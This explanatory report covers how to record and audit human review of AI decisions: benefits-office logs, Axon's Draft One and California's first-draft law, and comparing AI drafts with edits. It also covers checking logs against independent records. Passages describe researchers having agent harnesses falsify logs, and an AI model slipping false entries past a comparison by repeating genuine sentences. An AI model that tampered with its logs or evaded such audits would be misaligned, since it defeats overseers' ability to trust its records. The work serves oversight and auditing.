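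In an invented example, a loan portfolio of 1,000,000 has an assumed default probability of 3% and an assumed loss of 40% on default, which gives an expected loss of 12,000. The record keeps that figure, but a conclusion about the allowance for losses is withheld because nobody has established whether other required parts of the calculation are adequate. With only a single "approved" flag, the accountant would have had to either endorse the 12,000 or discard it.

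Huang and colleagues used 33 synthetic records to test a program that checks finished records. Two were acceptable and 31 had deliberate faults, including a missing conclusion, an unconfirmed signature, a doubtful item with no resolution or with two, and a source that had changed while its digest had not. The program judged all 33 correctly. Because the same people designed the rules and the tests, this shows only that software can enforce the rules, not whether accountants decide better under them. A record would still pass if somebody falsely marked a doubt as addressed or invented the sign-off.

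### What regulators ask for

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, advises organisations to log every time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. The ICO's *Human review* also recommends logging the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. If an organisation recorded reasons only for overrides, it would have no record of why reviewers agreed with the AI. The ICO also wants organisations to be able to re-examine decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable, which requires each entry to identify the reviewer.

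Medicine manufacturers in Europe may soon face more specific rules under PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. It covers AI models that inform a human operator's decision. If the manufacturer has tested such a model less thoroughly because a person makes the decision, it must describe that person's responsibility, monitor their training and the consistency of their performance, and keep records of the process. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review or test every output. The draft excludes language models from critical uses.

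The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported in February that the consultation on draft Annex 22 had drawn about 1,300 comments, and said it expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. It held a two-day workshop on the text in June and July. On 4 November the annex was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

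The same article, by a compliance consultant, shows why approvals need to be comparable. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing incidents, and its quality team approved each rating. Each approval looked reasonable, but when the company grouped several months of ratings by site, it found that one packaging site had never received a "high". The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and rated incidents as low or medium when it did not find words such as "sterile". Consistent outcome categories make this kind of grouping easier and faster than free-text approvals would.

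### Reasons that explain nothing

The reason field fails most often in practice. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two Saudi hospitals where doctors had to choose a reason from a menu whenever they overrode a medication alert. Between June 2015 and December 2017, doctors overrode 4.2 million alerts, 95% of the total. In 43% of those cases they chose "physician approved override", which repeats that a physician overrode the alert. In another 38% they chose the menu option "no overridden reason selected".

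Doctors typed their own reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those texts were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The doctors' decisions were better than the reasons they recorded. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overridden alerts and judged that doctors had been right to override 79% of them, but only 43% of those about newly recorded drug allergies. Nobody could tell the sound overrides from the dangerous ones by the recorded reasons, so the pharmacists had to go back to the patients' files.

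Better-worded menus help somewhat. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The most common reason doctors chose was "will monitor as recommended" (44%), which at least commits the doctor to something an auditor can look for later. Doctors chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation in only 18 of those cases. The study's reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides (about 32%) inappropriate.

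These are old studies of simple alerts that interrupted doctors constantly, with the Saudi hospitals generating more than three alerts for every inpatient medication order. A caseworker who handles forty claims a day has more time to write a sentence, but the benefits office could still learn from the menus. It should not preselect a reason, and each option should refer to something in the file, such as "another document supplies the missing evidence". Letting people select "no reason given" is better than requiring an explanation and getting filler such as "CCCC".

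Accepting and overriding should take about the same effort. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a paragraph, tired reviewers have a reason to accept. The office could ask for one menu choice in both cases and invite a sentence of explanation.

### Late reasons, bulk acceptance and shared accounts

Brandes points out that if a reviewer writes the reason three months later, after the claimant has appealed, a later reader cannot tell whether it is an accurate memory or a rationalisation. US courts handle this by judging a federal agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds afterwards but may not add new ones. The benefits office could adopt the same rule for its files. The reviewer of claim 4417 could later add the page of the employer's letter that states the earnings, but could not say they had relied on a bank statement that the entry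 did not mention.

If the entry records both when the reviewer made the decision and when they wrote the reason, reasons written long after the decision are easy to spot. If the software offers to draft the reason with AI, the entry should record that too, because the text may describe the model's reasoning instead of the reviewer's.

The record should show when a reviewer accepts recommendations in bulk. If a reviewer ticks forty claims in a list and presses "accept" once, the software could easily write forty normal-looking entries, each with a reviewer, a time and a signature, even though the reviewer opened none of the pages. It should instead leave the opening times empty and give all forty entries the same batch number. Bulk acceptance may be sensible for reminders about missing forms, but the office should block it for refusals.

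Shared accounts undermine every field that depends on the reviewer's identity. If four people at a counter use one login, the office cannot tell whose decisions to re-examine after a complaint, and an innocent colleague may get the blame. Section 11.10 of the US rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) requires written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their electronic signatures. A policy alone won't stop people from sharing an account when logging in takes two minutes. A card that logs each person in within seconds removes much of the temptation.

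People also distort records on purpose. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One of the 23 gave the account Brandes cites of mass changes that were reversed after an audit, and said people had made them to meet their performance targets. The survey did not count falsified records. Chappidi and colleagues list falsification, adjusted timing and favourable categorisation as things employees may do, but Brandes's summary presents them as things respondents had described.

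The survey covers record-keeping about algorithms in general, and its respondents were volunteers from an online panel, so it does not show how often reviewers distort their decisions. Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive.

A log that only allows additions would have preserved both the mass changes and their reversal. It would not stop a reviewer from entering a false reason. Performance targets make false reasons more likely, because reviewers will find ways to agree with the AI if the office rewards a low override rate.

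### Timing data and staff privacy

The opening and decision times are the most useful fields for detecting careless review, and the most intrusive. Most people need more than half a minute to read a 150-word page. If a reviewer repeatedly accepts such pages within four seconds, the office has good evidence that the reviewer is not reading them. The times can also protect staff. The ICO recommends manageable caseloads, and a reviewer accused of carelessness could use the log to show that the office had allowed only forty seconds per claim.

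The objection is that the office now times its employees all day. Some respondents to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues reported that after record-keeping began, employees became less active, or depressed and less focused. Only 18% of respondents agreed that reuse of the records for other purposes was a concern in their organisation, which suggests that few had thought about who might later want the data.

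Timing is also easy to misread and to game. The reviewer of claim 4417 might have studied the file first and then, quite properly, decided within ten seconds of opening the recommendation. Chappidi and colleagues describe how staff whose employers tracked office attendance by badge began "coffee badging", which meant tapping in and leaving soon after. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. If a benefits office required two minutes per claim, reviewers would probably just leave the page open for that long.

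Several limits would meet part of the objection:

- The office records when the page opened and when the reviewer decided, plus the scrolling data it needs to prove what was visible. It does not record keystrokes, mouse movements or webcam images.
- Managers see figures for whole teams, and none for teams so small that the figures would identify someone.
- An auditor may look up one person's times only for an appeal, a complaint or a documented investigation, and the system logs each lookup.
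- The office does not use the times for pay, ranking or daily targets, and tells staff this before it starts recording.
- It deletes the opening times and scrolling data once the appeal deadline has passed, unless the law requires it to keep them longer. The decision, its time and the reason stay.

Removing a field from a signed entry would invalidate the signature, so the office needs to plan for deletion. It can store the opening time and scrolling data in a separate file with a secret random value, and put only the file's digest in the entry. After the office deletes the file, the entry's signature will still be valid, and nobody can work out the times from the digest.

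These limits work only if managers keep to them, which a reviewer can't easily check. Giving staff representatives access to the list of lookups would help, because they could see who looked at whose times and the reason they gave.

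## Keeping the AI's first draft

If an AI drafts a letter and the reviewer edits it, the log entry is "accepted with edits" whether the reviewer moved a comma or corrected the main point. Telling these apart requires the *first draft*, the text exactly as the AI produced it. American police departments have had the most public argument about keeping first drafts, because courts use police reports to decide whether to hold people in jail, and because one popular drafting tool was built to discard its drafts.

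### The drafts that Draft One discarded

Draft One is made by Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative of the incident. Draft One doesn't use the video. Where the audio lacks a detail, the draft has a bracketed placeholder for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits it or pastes it into the department's own records system.

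In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not, at the time, store the first draft or any intermediate versions. The draft was lost once an officer had pasted the text elsewhere and closed the browser tab. An Axon product manager had said at a recorded roundtable that "that's by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

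The logs showed little except that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list its AI-drafted reports. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office found more than 3,000, but only because each contained a searchable line about the software.

If a police report includes a threatening gesture by a suspect, nobody can tell without the AI's first draft whether the officer saw the gesture or the AI inferred it from the audio. A suspect's "yeah", said only to show that they are listening, could be written up as a confession. EFF also points out that an officer whose testimony contradicts their report could blame the AI for the contradictory passage, and nobody could easily disprove it.

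Another Axon manager argued that officers who use a word processor do not have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a typed report comes from one person's thinking, whereas a Draft One report comes from two parties and could count as two records. EFF is right, because an officer who deletes a typed sentence is revising their own account. A sentence from the AI may describe something the officer never noticed, and if it stays in the report, it becomes the officer's recollection.

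Prosecutors may have to find every stored draft and give it to the defence, which takes staff time. But a draft can show where the report came from, which is why the defence would want it and also why it should be kept.

### California's law

An early version of California's SB 524, summarised in the California Legislature's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, would have required police to keep every draft of a report before the final one. By July 2025 the bill required them to keep only the first draft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025) reproduces a text that would also have required a log of who changed a report, but the final law does not require one.

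The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, told the committee that Draft One could already do everything the bill required and that police would only need to adjust its settings. By Axon's own account, this was not true of keeping the first draft. The Peace Officers Research Association of California opposed the bill, objecting to the cost of storage, training and staff time. It also feared that a notice on every page would make reports look unreliable even if an officer had used AI only to correct grammar.

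California's *Penal Code section 13663* took effect in January 2026. A police agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines a first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage the AI used. Each report must name the AI program and carry a signature verifying that the officer reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

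The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat a false sentence the officer deleted as something the officer said. This answers part of Axon's worry about disclosure.

When the governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that departments would have to stop using Axon's product unless Axon changed it or officers saved the drafts themselves, and Axon then changed it.

### What Axon stores now

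Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, describes a feature, planned for release in December 2025, that keeps original drafts. It is available only to US law enforcement and is off by default because, Axon says, departments should update their policies before the software starts storing anything. An administrator with permission to change the Draft One settings has to turn it on, so a California department that leaves it off and has no other copy of its drafts is breaking the law.

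| Material | What the software keeps |
|---|---|
| The AI's text before the officer inserts it into the report | The full text, if retention is on |
| Details the officer speaks or types for the AI to work into the draft | Only a note of whether the officer gave any |
| Versions between the first draft and the final report | Nothing |
| Deliberate errors, headers and footers that the software adds later | Not part of the stored draft |
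| The request for a draft | The officer, the footage, the type of incident, the level of charge and whether there was an arrest |
| The officer's signature | The event and the full wording of the statement |

The software keeps drafts indefinitely unless something triggers their deletion, and the triggers vary by Axon product. In Axon Evidence, which stores footage, an administrator can set each draft to be deleted once all the footage it was based on is gone. Departments often have different deletion dates for footage and reports, so Axon advises against this setting if reports must be kept longer. In Axon Records, where officers write reports, drafts are deleted when the department expunges the report. They are also deleted if it redacts the narrative while sealing part of an incident, so a department that needs the draft has to download it first. In a third product, Axon Standards, nobody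 can delete drafts.

Administrators can download the drafts as plain text, and the software logs each download and deletion. It also has a report, which EFF could not find in 2025, of how much each officer uses Draft One.

The most serious gap in the record is the officer's own input. Before the AI writes the draft, the officer can dictate or type extra details, which the AI works into the narrative. A sentence in the stored draft such as "The suspect smelled of alcohol" could have come from those details or from the recording. The footage can often show which. But a department can also let officers generate a draft from their notes alone, and then the stored draft is the AI's version of an account that no longer exists. Storing that draft still satisfies the letter of the California law. The benefits office's decision record avoids this problem because it lists a digest of every input, provided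 the office also keeps what staff type.

It is also unclear what happens to drafts the officer asks the AI to replace. The officer can ask for a shorter or longer version, or add details, before inserting the text, but Axon describes the stored draft as the initial version that the officer reviews before inserting it. An officer who dislikes how the AI describes a struggle could keep asking for new versions until the wording suits them, and an auditor would need every version to see that.

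### Two Arizona cases

An Arizona court has already ruled on a police report whose authorship was unclear. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* describes a man arrested on 29 October 2026 after a state trooper reported him driving at over 100 mph and smelling of alcohol. The report ended with a notice that the trooper had used an AI tool called Truleo and that all facts came from the trooper's account. Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, did not have that account. He ruled that he could not tell which allegations the AI had written, and so could not find probable cause, the reasonable grounds a court needs to keep someone in custody.

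Later in November Fenzel considered a Draft One report from the town of Gilbert, covered in ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. He found no probable cause for the most serious charge because the narrative did not show that the alleged victim feared immediate injury. He accepted the lesser charges but gave the report limited weight because he did not know how much the AI had contributed. Gilbert's police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had made such findings, so this is only one official's view so far.

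These rulings are close to what the Californian police association feared, since the officer's own notice raised the question in both cases. A stored draft could have helped answer it. If the AI had only tidied the trooper's grammar, comparing the trooper's original text with the AI's version would have quickly shown that.

County prosecutors have suggested a longer notice stating that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organisation. An officer who dictated the whole account could perhaps sign that truthfully. The statement would be false for a typical Draft One report, because the software composes the narrative from the recording and chooses which facts to include.

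### Planted errors, minimum edits and signatures

Draft One has three optional or adjustable safeguards against officers who sign without reading.

A department can have the software insert absurd sentences into the draft, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels. The officer cannot submit the report without removing them. Phoenix police are testing Draft One through December 2026. City councilwoman Ann O'Brien told ABC15 that each draft contains an error so that officers can't "just check a box" (*Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio*, 2026).

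Removing the squirrels shows that somebody looked at that part of the page, but they could have spotted a squirrel while skimming, without comparing the rest with the footage. The mistakes that matter read like ordinary police prose. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test on a past Australian case in which Draft One reported that a person with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life. On the recording, she had said there were "no threats or anything like that". An officer caught the mistake by going back to the footage.

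A plausible planted error, such as a wrong street name, would test careful reading better. It would also be riskier, because an officer might rephrase the sentence without fixing the error, and the software might then fail to detect it and let it through.

The second safeguard is a minimum amount of editing. The department chooses 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words, and the software either blocks a report with fewer changes or warns the officer. Moving words, deleting them and filling in placeholders all count as changes, but removing a planted error does not. An officer with a 400-word draft could therefore meet the 10% minimum by cutting one 40-word paragraph without reading the others. An officer who checks every line of an accurate draft would still have to alter it to meet the minimum.

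The third is the signature, which the officer types under a statement that they reviewed the report in detail, that it matches their recollection, and that they are willing to testify to it. Because the department can change this wording, it helps that the log stores the full text each time. The signature identifies who vouched for the report, and the question of who is liable comes later. The signature is weak evidence that anyone read the report. In Axon Evidence, officers can also copy up to half the draft in short pieces before the software asks them to sign.

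EFF found that Axon had told one Colorado department that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times. The log of draft requests is a more useful check. By default, Draft One blocks drafts of reports about felonies or arrests. Because the log stores what the officer entered about the incident, a supervisor can see whether an officer was blocked and then entered a lesser charge to get a draft.

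### Comparing the draft with the final text

With both texts in hand, software can work out what changed. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, did this for 62,811 sections of medical notes that AI tools had drafted from conversations and doctors had then edited. Their software worked as follows:

1. It compared the sentences in the draft with those in the final note and gave each pair a similarity score out of 100.
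2. It matched sentences one to one if they scored at least 75.
3. It labelled a matched pair "equal" if the score was at least 97, and a replacement if it was lower.
4. It treated unmatched draft sentences as deleted and unmatched final sentences as new.
5. Within each replacement, it listed the words that the doctor had removed and added.

This is a sensible method for finding patterns in thousands of notes, but it can mislead an auditor who wants to know what happened in one case. Suppose the reviewer of claim 4417 accepts the recommendation to ask for the March payslip, and the AI drafts a short letter that gets the main point wrong. One reviewer might change a single word, while another might rewrite the whole letter in a plainer style.

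| AI's first draft | One-word edit | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Thank you for your claim. | Thank you for your claim. | Thanks for applying. |
| We have received your tenancy agreement and your payslips for January and February. | We have received your tenancy agreement and your payslips for January and February. | Your tenancy agreement and January and February payslips have arrived. |
| You do not need to send us your payslip for March. | You do **now** need to send us your payslip for March. | A March payslip is unnecessary. |
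| Please reply within 14 days if your address or income changes. | Please reply within 14 days if your address or income changes. | Tell us within two weeks about any new address or income. |

The first reviewer changed one word in 40, or 2.5%, and reversed the letter's meaning. The second removed 27 of the 40 words, or 67.5%, and kept the AI's mistake. Under Axon's rule, the first reviewer's correct letter would fail even the 10% minimum, while the second's wrong letter would pass the 40% minimum.

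Aligning the sentences does not help much here. The third sentence of the draft has 50 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, and the first reviewer changed one of them. If the similarity score is the percentage of matching characters, the two versions score 98, so the software would label them "equal" and never compare the words. None of the second reviewer's rewritten sentences would reach 75, so the software would report that this reviewer deleted the AI's letter and wrote a new one.

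The office therefore has to compare what the texts claim as well as how they are worded. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) proposes a score for this. It was designed to compare an AI's draft with a reply that a clinician wrote, but it can also be applied to an edited letter. A language model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for the same content in the draft. This gives the amount of matching content $M$, the content $D$ that the clinician would have to delete from the draft, and the content $A$ that they would have to add:

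$$P = \frac{M}{M + D}, \qquad R = \frac{M}{M + A}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of the draft that can stay, $R$ is the share of the final content that the draft already had, and $F_1$ combines them. Counted by sentence, the one-word edit has three matches, one deletion and one addition, so $P$, $R$ and $F_1$ are all 0.75. The full rewrite has four matches and scores 1.00, which is correct because the second reviewer changed only the style.

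Even this score gives "Thank you for your claim" as much weight as the sentence about the payslip. It also depends on a language model distinguishing "not" from "now". As a simple extra check, software could flag every change to a number, date, name or negative word, whatever the overall score, and a person could look at those first.

Small changes of this kind are common in real notes. Zhou and colleagues looked for hedging words, such as "likely", in the text that doctors had replaced. In 4,803 sections the replacement added hedging where the AI's wording had none, and in 3,135 it removed all hedging. Changing "has pneumonia" to "likely has pneumonia" adds only one word, but it may lead the patient's next doctor to order different tests. Word lists are a crude way to detect hedging, though. The second most frequent swap in the data was "or" for "if", which may have nothing to do with certainty.

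### Sorting the changes

Most edits do not correct errors. *Editing with AI* (2025) examined 84 edits that doctors made to AI answers to patients' questions. Of these, 63 deleted redundant detail, 43 added content, 9 changed wording, and only 27 corrected wrong or ambiguous content, with some edits counted under more than one type. The doctors mainly found the AI long-winded, so an office that used the volume of edits to measure the AI's accuracy would mostly be measuring its wordiness.

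Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, sort doctors' edits to AI-written notes by whether they change medical content or only format and style, whether the documents or conversation the AI received support a change in content, and whether most doctors would make the same change or it reflects one person's habits. From 30,000 patient visits in which doctors had edited notes from a commercial AI tool, they estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's input did not support.

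Those changes may be correct, since the doctor may have examined the patient in silence or spoken to a colleague in the corridor. They are probably the clearest evidence that a person contributed, because the AI could not have supplied them. But an auditor can't verify them from the AI's input, so the person who adds a fact should note its source, as the reviewer of claim 4417 did with the employer's letter. The estimate comes from language models sorting the edits, including guesses at what each doctor intended.

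### Unchanged text and inherited claims

If a sentence in the AI's draft is unchanged in the final text, the reviewer may have checked it against the file and found it correct, or may never have read it. Comparing the two texts cannot show which happened. Timing data can show that the reviewer read too quickly, but cannot confirm that they checked any facts.

The opposite problem arises when a reviewer rewords the AI's text. A healthcare worker told the Californian committee that an AI tool had described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in their yard. If a doctor had changed this to "history of injecting drugs", a word-by-word comparison would have credited the phrase to the doctor, although the false claim came from the AI.

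An experiment suggests that this happens often. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 practising primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, these were a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, between 35% and 45% sent the faulty messages unedited, and only one doctor caught all four errors.

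At least 65% of the doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent the message untouched, so at least 20%, or four of the 20, edited the message and left the error in. A log would have shown these messages as "accepted with edits", which sounds safer than "accepted". With the sick child, 15 doctors missed the problem and no more than nine sent the draft untouched, so at least six edited it without noticing that it was about the wrong illness.

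The experiment was small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients or less careful at the end of a long day. Ninety per cent said they trusted the AI, and that trust was usually justified, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error.

Other research is more favorable to human review. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. It adds that omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to think of what is not on the page. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and finds that in real clinics nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. Many of these studies measured the number of edits or message length, and neither measure would have shown whether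 the doctors in the simulation caught the emergency.

### What the benefits office should keep

A drafted letter counts as a recommendation, so the AI's first draft belongs in the signed decision record. The software should save it before the reviewer can edit it. The office should also keep each redraft the reviewer requests, the instructions typed to get it, and the final letter, but not the keystrokes in between.

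The system should keep drafts from the first day and delete them on the same date as the letter. Plain-text drafts take up far less space than screenshots, so the main burden will be the staff time needed to find the right drafts and remove other people's details before an appeal.

Old drafts can also harm the people they describe. If the AI wrongly wrote that the claimant was hiding income and the reviewer deleted the sentence, the accusation is still in the stored draft, and a colleague who searches the file two years later might take it for a finding. Axon marks every stored draft as AI-generated when someone opens it. The benefits office should do the same. It should also store the drafts outside the ordinary case file and let only people handling an appeal, a complaint or an audit open them.

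## Auditing the records for mismatches and omissions

The benefits office now keeps signed recommendations, display logs, reviewers' decisions and first drafts, but somebody still has to judge whether the arrangement works. An auditor who starts by opening files and looking for anything odd can always explain away an awkward case afterwards. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends deciding four things first: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

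"Our staff review every AI recommendation" settles none of these. The office could replace it with two narrower claims:

| | Every decision is on record | Screens match the signed records |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Record-keeping rules, version 3: every decision letter needs a decision record | Display rules, version 2: the page shows the values and caveats in the signed record |
| Scope | Decision letters posted from April to June 2026, without reprints | The page open at each of those decisions |
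| Records and writers | Decision records (case system) and posting log (mail system, run by another department) | Signed records (validation service) and screenshots (a separate tool) |
| Decision rule | One letter without a record contradicts the claim | The mismatch rate must be below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence |

The posting log is an *independent record*. It covers the same events as the decision records, and the people who run the case system cannot change it.

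Zhao allows three verdicts. A claim is *contradicted* if the records show a single violation within its scope. It is *supported* only if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action followed the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao does not cover sampling, so the rule for the second claim comes from ordinary audit statistics.

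### Four emails

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the email goes out. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

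The first email met the policy because all three records agree. For the second, the agent logged that the user had clicked a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval. This one email contradicts the claim about March, even if all the others met the policy.

The firm lost the server's log for the hour of the third email while moving data. Nobody can tell whether an approval existed, and Zhao warns that reporting a violation would be an error. The fourth email appears only in the gateway's records. The agent's signed log passes verification but lists only the other three emails. A person may have used the agent's account to send the fourth, so it is also undecidable.

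### Why valid signatures do not show that a log is complete

The fourth email is an example of a general problem, for which Zhao gives a short proof. Suppose the audited office writes all the records the auditor can read, and that it may leave out a decision but never invents one. Consider two possible histories of the quarter. In $H_1$, every decision followed the policy and is in the log. $H_2$ is the same except for one extra decision that broke the policy, which the office did not record. If $R(H)$ stands for the records that the auditor can read, then

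$$R(H_1) = R(H_2)$$

The auditor has the same files in both histories, so must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for $H_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong for $H_1$, which leaves "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside timestamps do not change this, because they cover only the entries the office wrote, which are identical in both histories.

The argument does not apply if every decision must pass through a system that the office does not control, because the extra decision in $H_2$ would then leave a trace in that system.

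Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on coding agents. The software that runs such an agent also writes the log of what the agent did. The researchers added a hash chain to one program's log and made the program falsify the log while running. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. They also kept a log outside the program, at the points where the program contacted the model and acted on the computer. Comparing the two logs in both directions exposed all 28 faults.

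That test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before the records were created. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for checking logs against the outside log. Twenty people read altered and unaltered logs without it, with three readers for each copy. By majority vote, they recognised 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. Omissions also occurred without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program, left some of the model's requests out of its log in 19 of 28 runs.

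The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and were run on five programs, so a benefits office can infer little about its own logs from the percentages. The hash chain result still applies to those logs, because it follows from how a hash chain works.

### Matching 12,000 letters to 11,991 records

From April to June, the mail system sent 12,000 decision letters, each for a different decision. The case system has 11,991 decision records for the same period, and all their signatures verify.

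The auditor should first check that these are all the office's records. The first 11,991 entries of a valid hash chain are also a valid chain, so a log with its end cut off still verifies. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, recommends storing the entry count and latest digest elsewhere. The last entry is also the easiest to alter without detection. In tests for *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, but missed them at the end because no later entry contained the altered entry's digest.

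Next, the auditor gets the posting log directly from the mail department and matches letters to records by reference number. Subtracting the totals is not enough:

$$12{,}000 - 11{,}991 = 9$$

Nine is the minimum number of letters without a record. If 20 of the records belonged to decisions for which no letter went out, the totals would be the same, but 29 letters would have no record. The auditor therefore has to look for a record for every letter and a letter for every record. Here every record matches a letter, so exactly nine decisions have no record.

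Each record may match only one letter. Dai and colleagues asked an AI model to slip false entries past their comparison. Newly written text never got through, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence did, until the researchers let each genuine entry count only once.

Sampling the decision records would not have revealed the nine gaps. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, warns in *AS 2315*, its standard on sampling, that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor can start from shipping documents. Here, the posting log serves the same purpose as those documents.

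Sampling the letters would work but take a large sample. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, give a formula that they developed for election audits. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of $b$ faulty items among $N$, an auditor needs about

$$u = \left(N - \frac{b-1}{2}\right)\left(1 - 0.05^{1/b}\right)$$

different items. With $N = 12{,}000$ and $b = 9$, that is about 3,400 letters. A computer can match all 12,000 in seconds, so there is no reason to sample.

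The nine letters show that not every decision is on record, but they do not establish that the AI decided those claims without a reviewer. A reviewer may have decided all nine during an hour when the log was not working. The office cannot determine whether anyone reviewed them until it finds other evidence, such as a signed note in the file.

The match also depends on the mail department being independent. If one administrator can edit both systems, the auditor needs a count that the administrator can't edit, such as the one on the postal company's invoice. The match will also miss any decision that produced neither a letter nor a record. For granted claims, the bank's list of payments would offer another check.

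### Sampling screens for mismatches

Comparing screens with signed records takes more work. At a minute each, 3,000 screenshots take 50 hours, so sampling makes sense here. Suppose the auditor compares 3,000 randomly chosen screenshots with the signed records and finds no mismatch. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the highest rate still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence:

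$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.0998\%$$

So the mismatch rate is below about 0.1%. If it were 0.1% or more, fewer than 5% of such samples would come out clean. To plan the sample in advance, the auditor can turn the calculation round and ask how many screens give a 95% chance of meeting a fault that affects one display in 1,000:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.001)} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

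The answer is 2,995. Aslam and colleagues also give a simpler version for mental arithmetic, the rule of three, which uses a sample large enough that you would expect it to contain three faults. For a fault rate of one in 1,000, that means a sample of 3,000.

Both calculations allow the auditor to draw the same screen twice. If each screen can be drawn only once and 12 of the 12,000 screens are faulty, the formula for the letters gives a sample size of 2,650.

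A rate just under 0.1% is still about a dozen wrong screens in the quarter. The figure also depends on several assumptions:

- Every page in scope had the same chance of selection. If the screenshot tool fails on one type of laptop, the result does not cover those laptops.
- The auditor chose the screens at random. With 3,000 consecutive ones, a fault that appeared only in May could escape entirely.
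- The comparison recognises every mismatch. If it finds only a share $s$ of them, the limit rises to $p_{\max}/s$, or about 0.11% when $s$ is 90%.
- The result applies to April to June. It does not cover a template that the office installed in July.

One mismatch in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The sample would then neither support nor contradict the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. The auditor should not keep sampling until the figure looks better, because the 95% confidence level applies to a sample size fixed in advance.

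Random sampling can also miss faults that affect only a few important cases, such as the old template's rounding of scores just below 0.600. If only four of the 12,000 claims had such scores, a sample of 3,000 would miss all four almost one time in three. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. The auditor should therefore check every claim with a score close to 0.600 and sample the rest.

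### Planting harmless mismatches

A clean sample means little if the comparison can't detect mismatches, so the auditor can plant some to test it. For example, the auditor could create a claim from an invented person with a signed score of 0.596 and have the screen show "0.60". Other planted claims could show an expired recommendation, half a caveat or the reasons from another claim. The mail and payment systems must block these claims so that no letter or money goes out. The auditor keeps the list of planted cases and removes them from the office's statistics afterwards.

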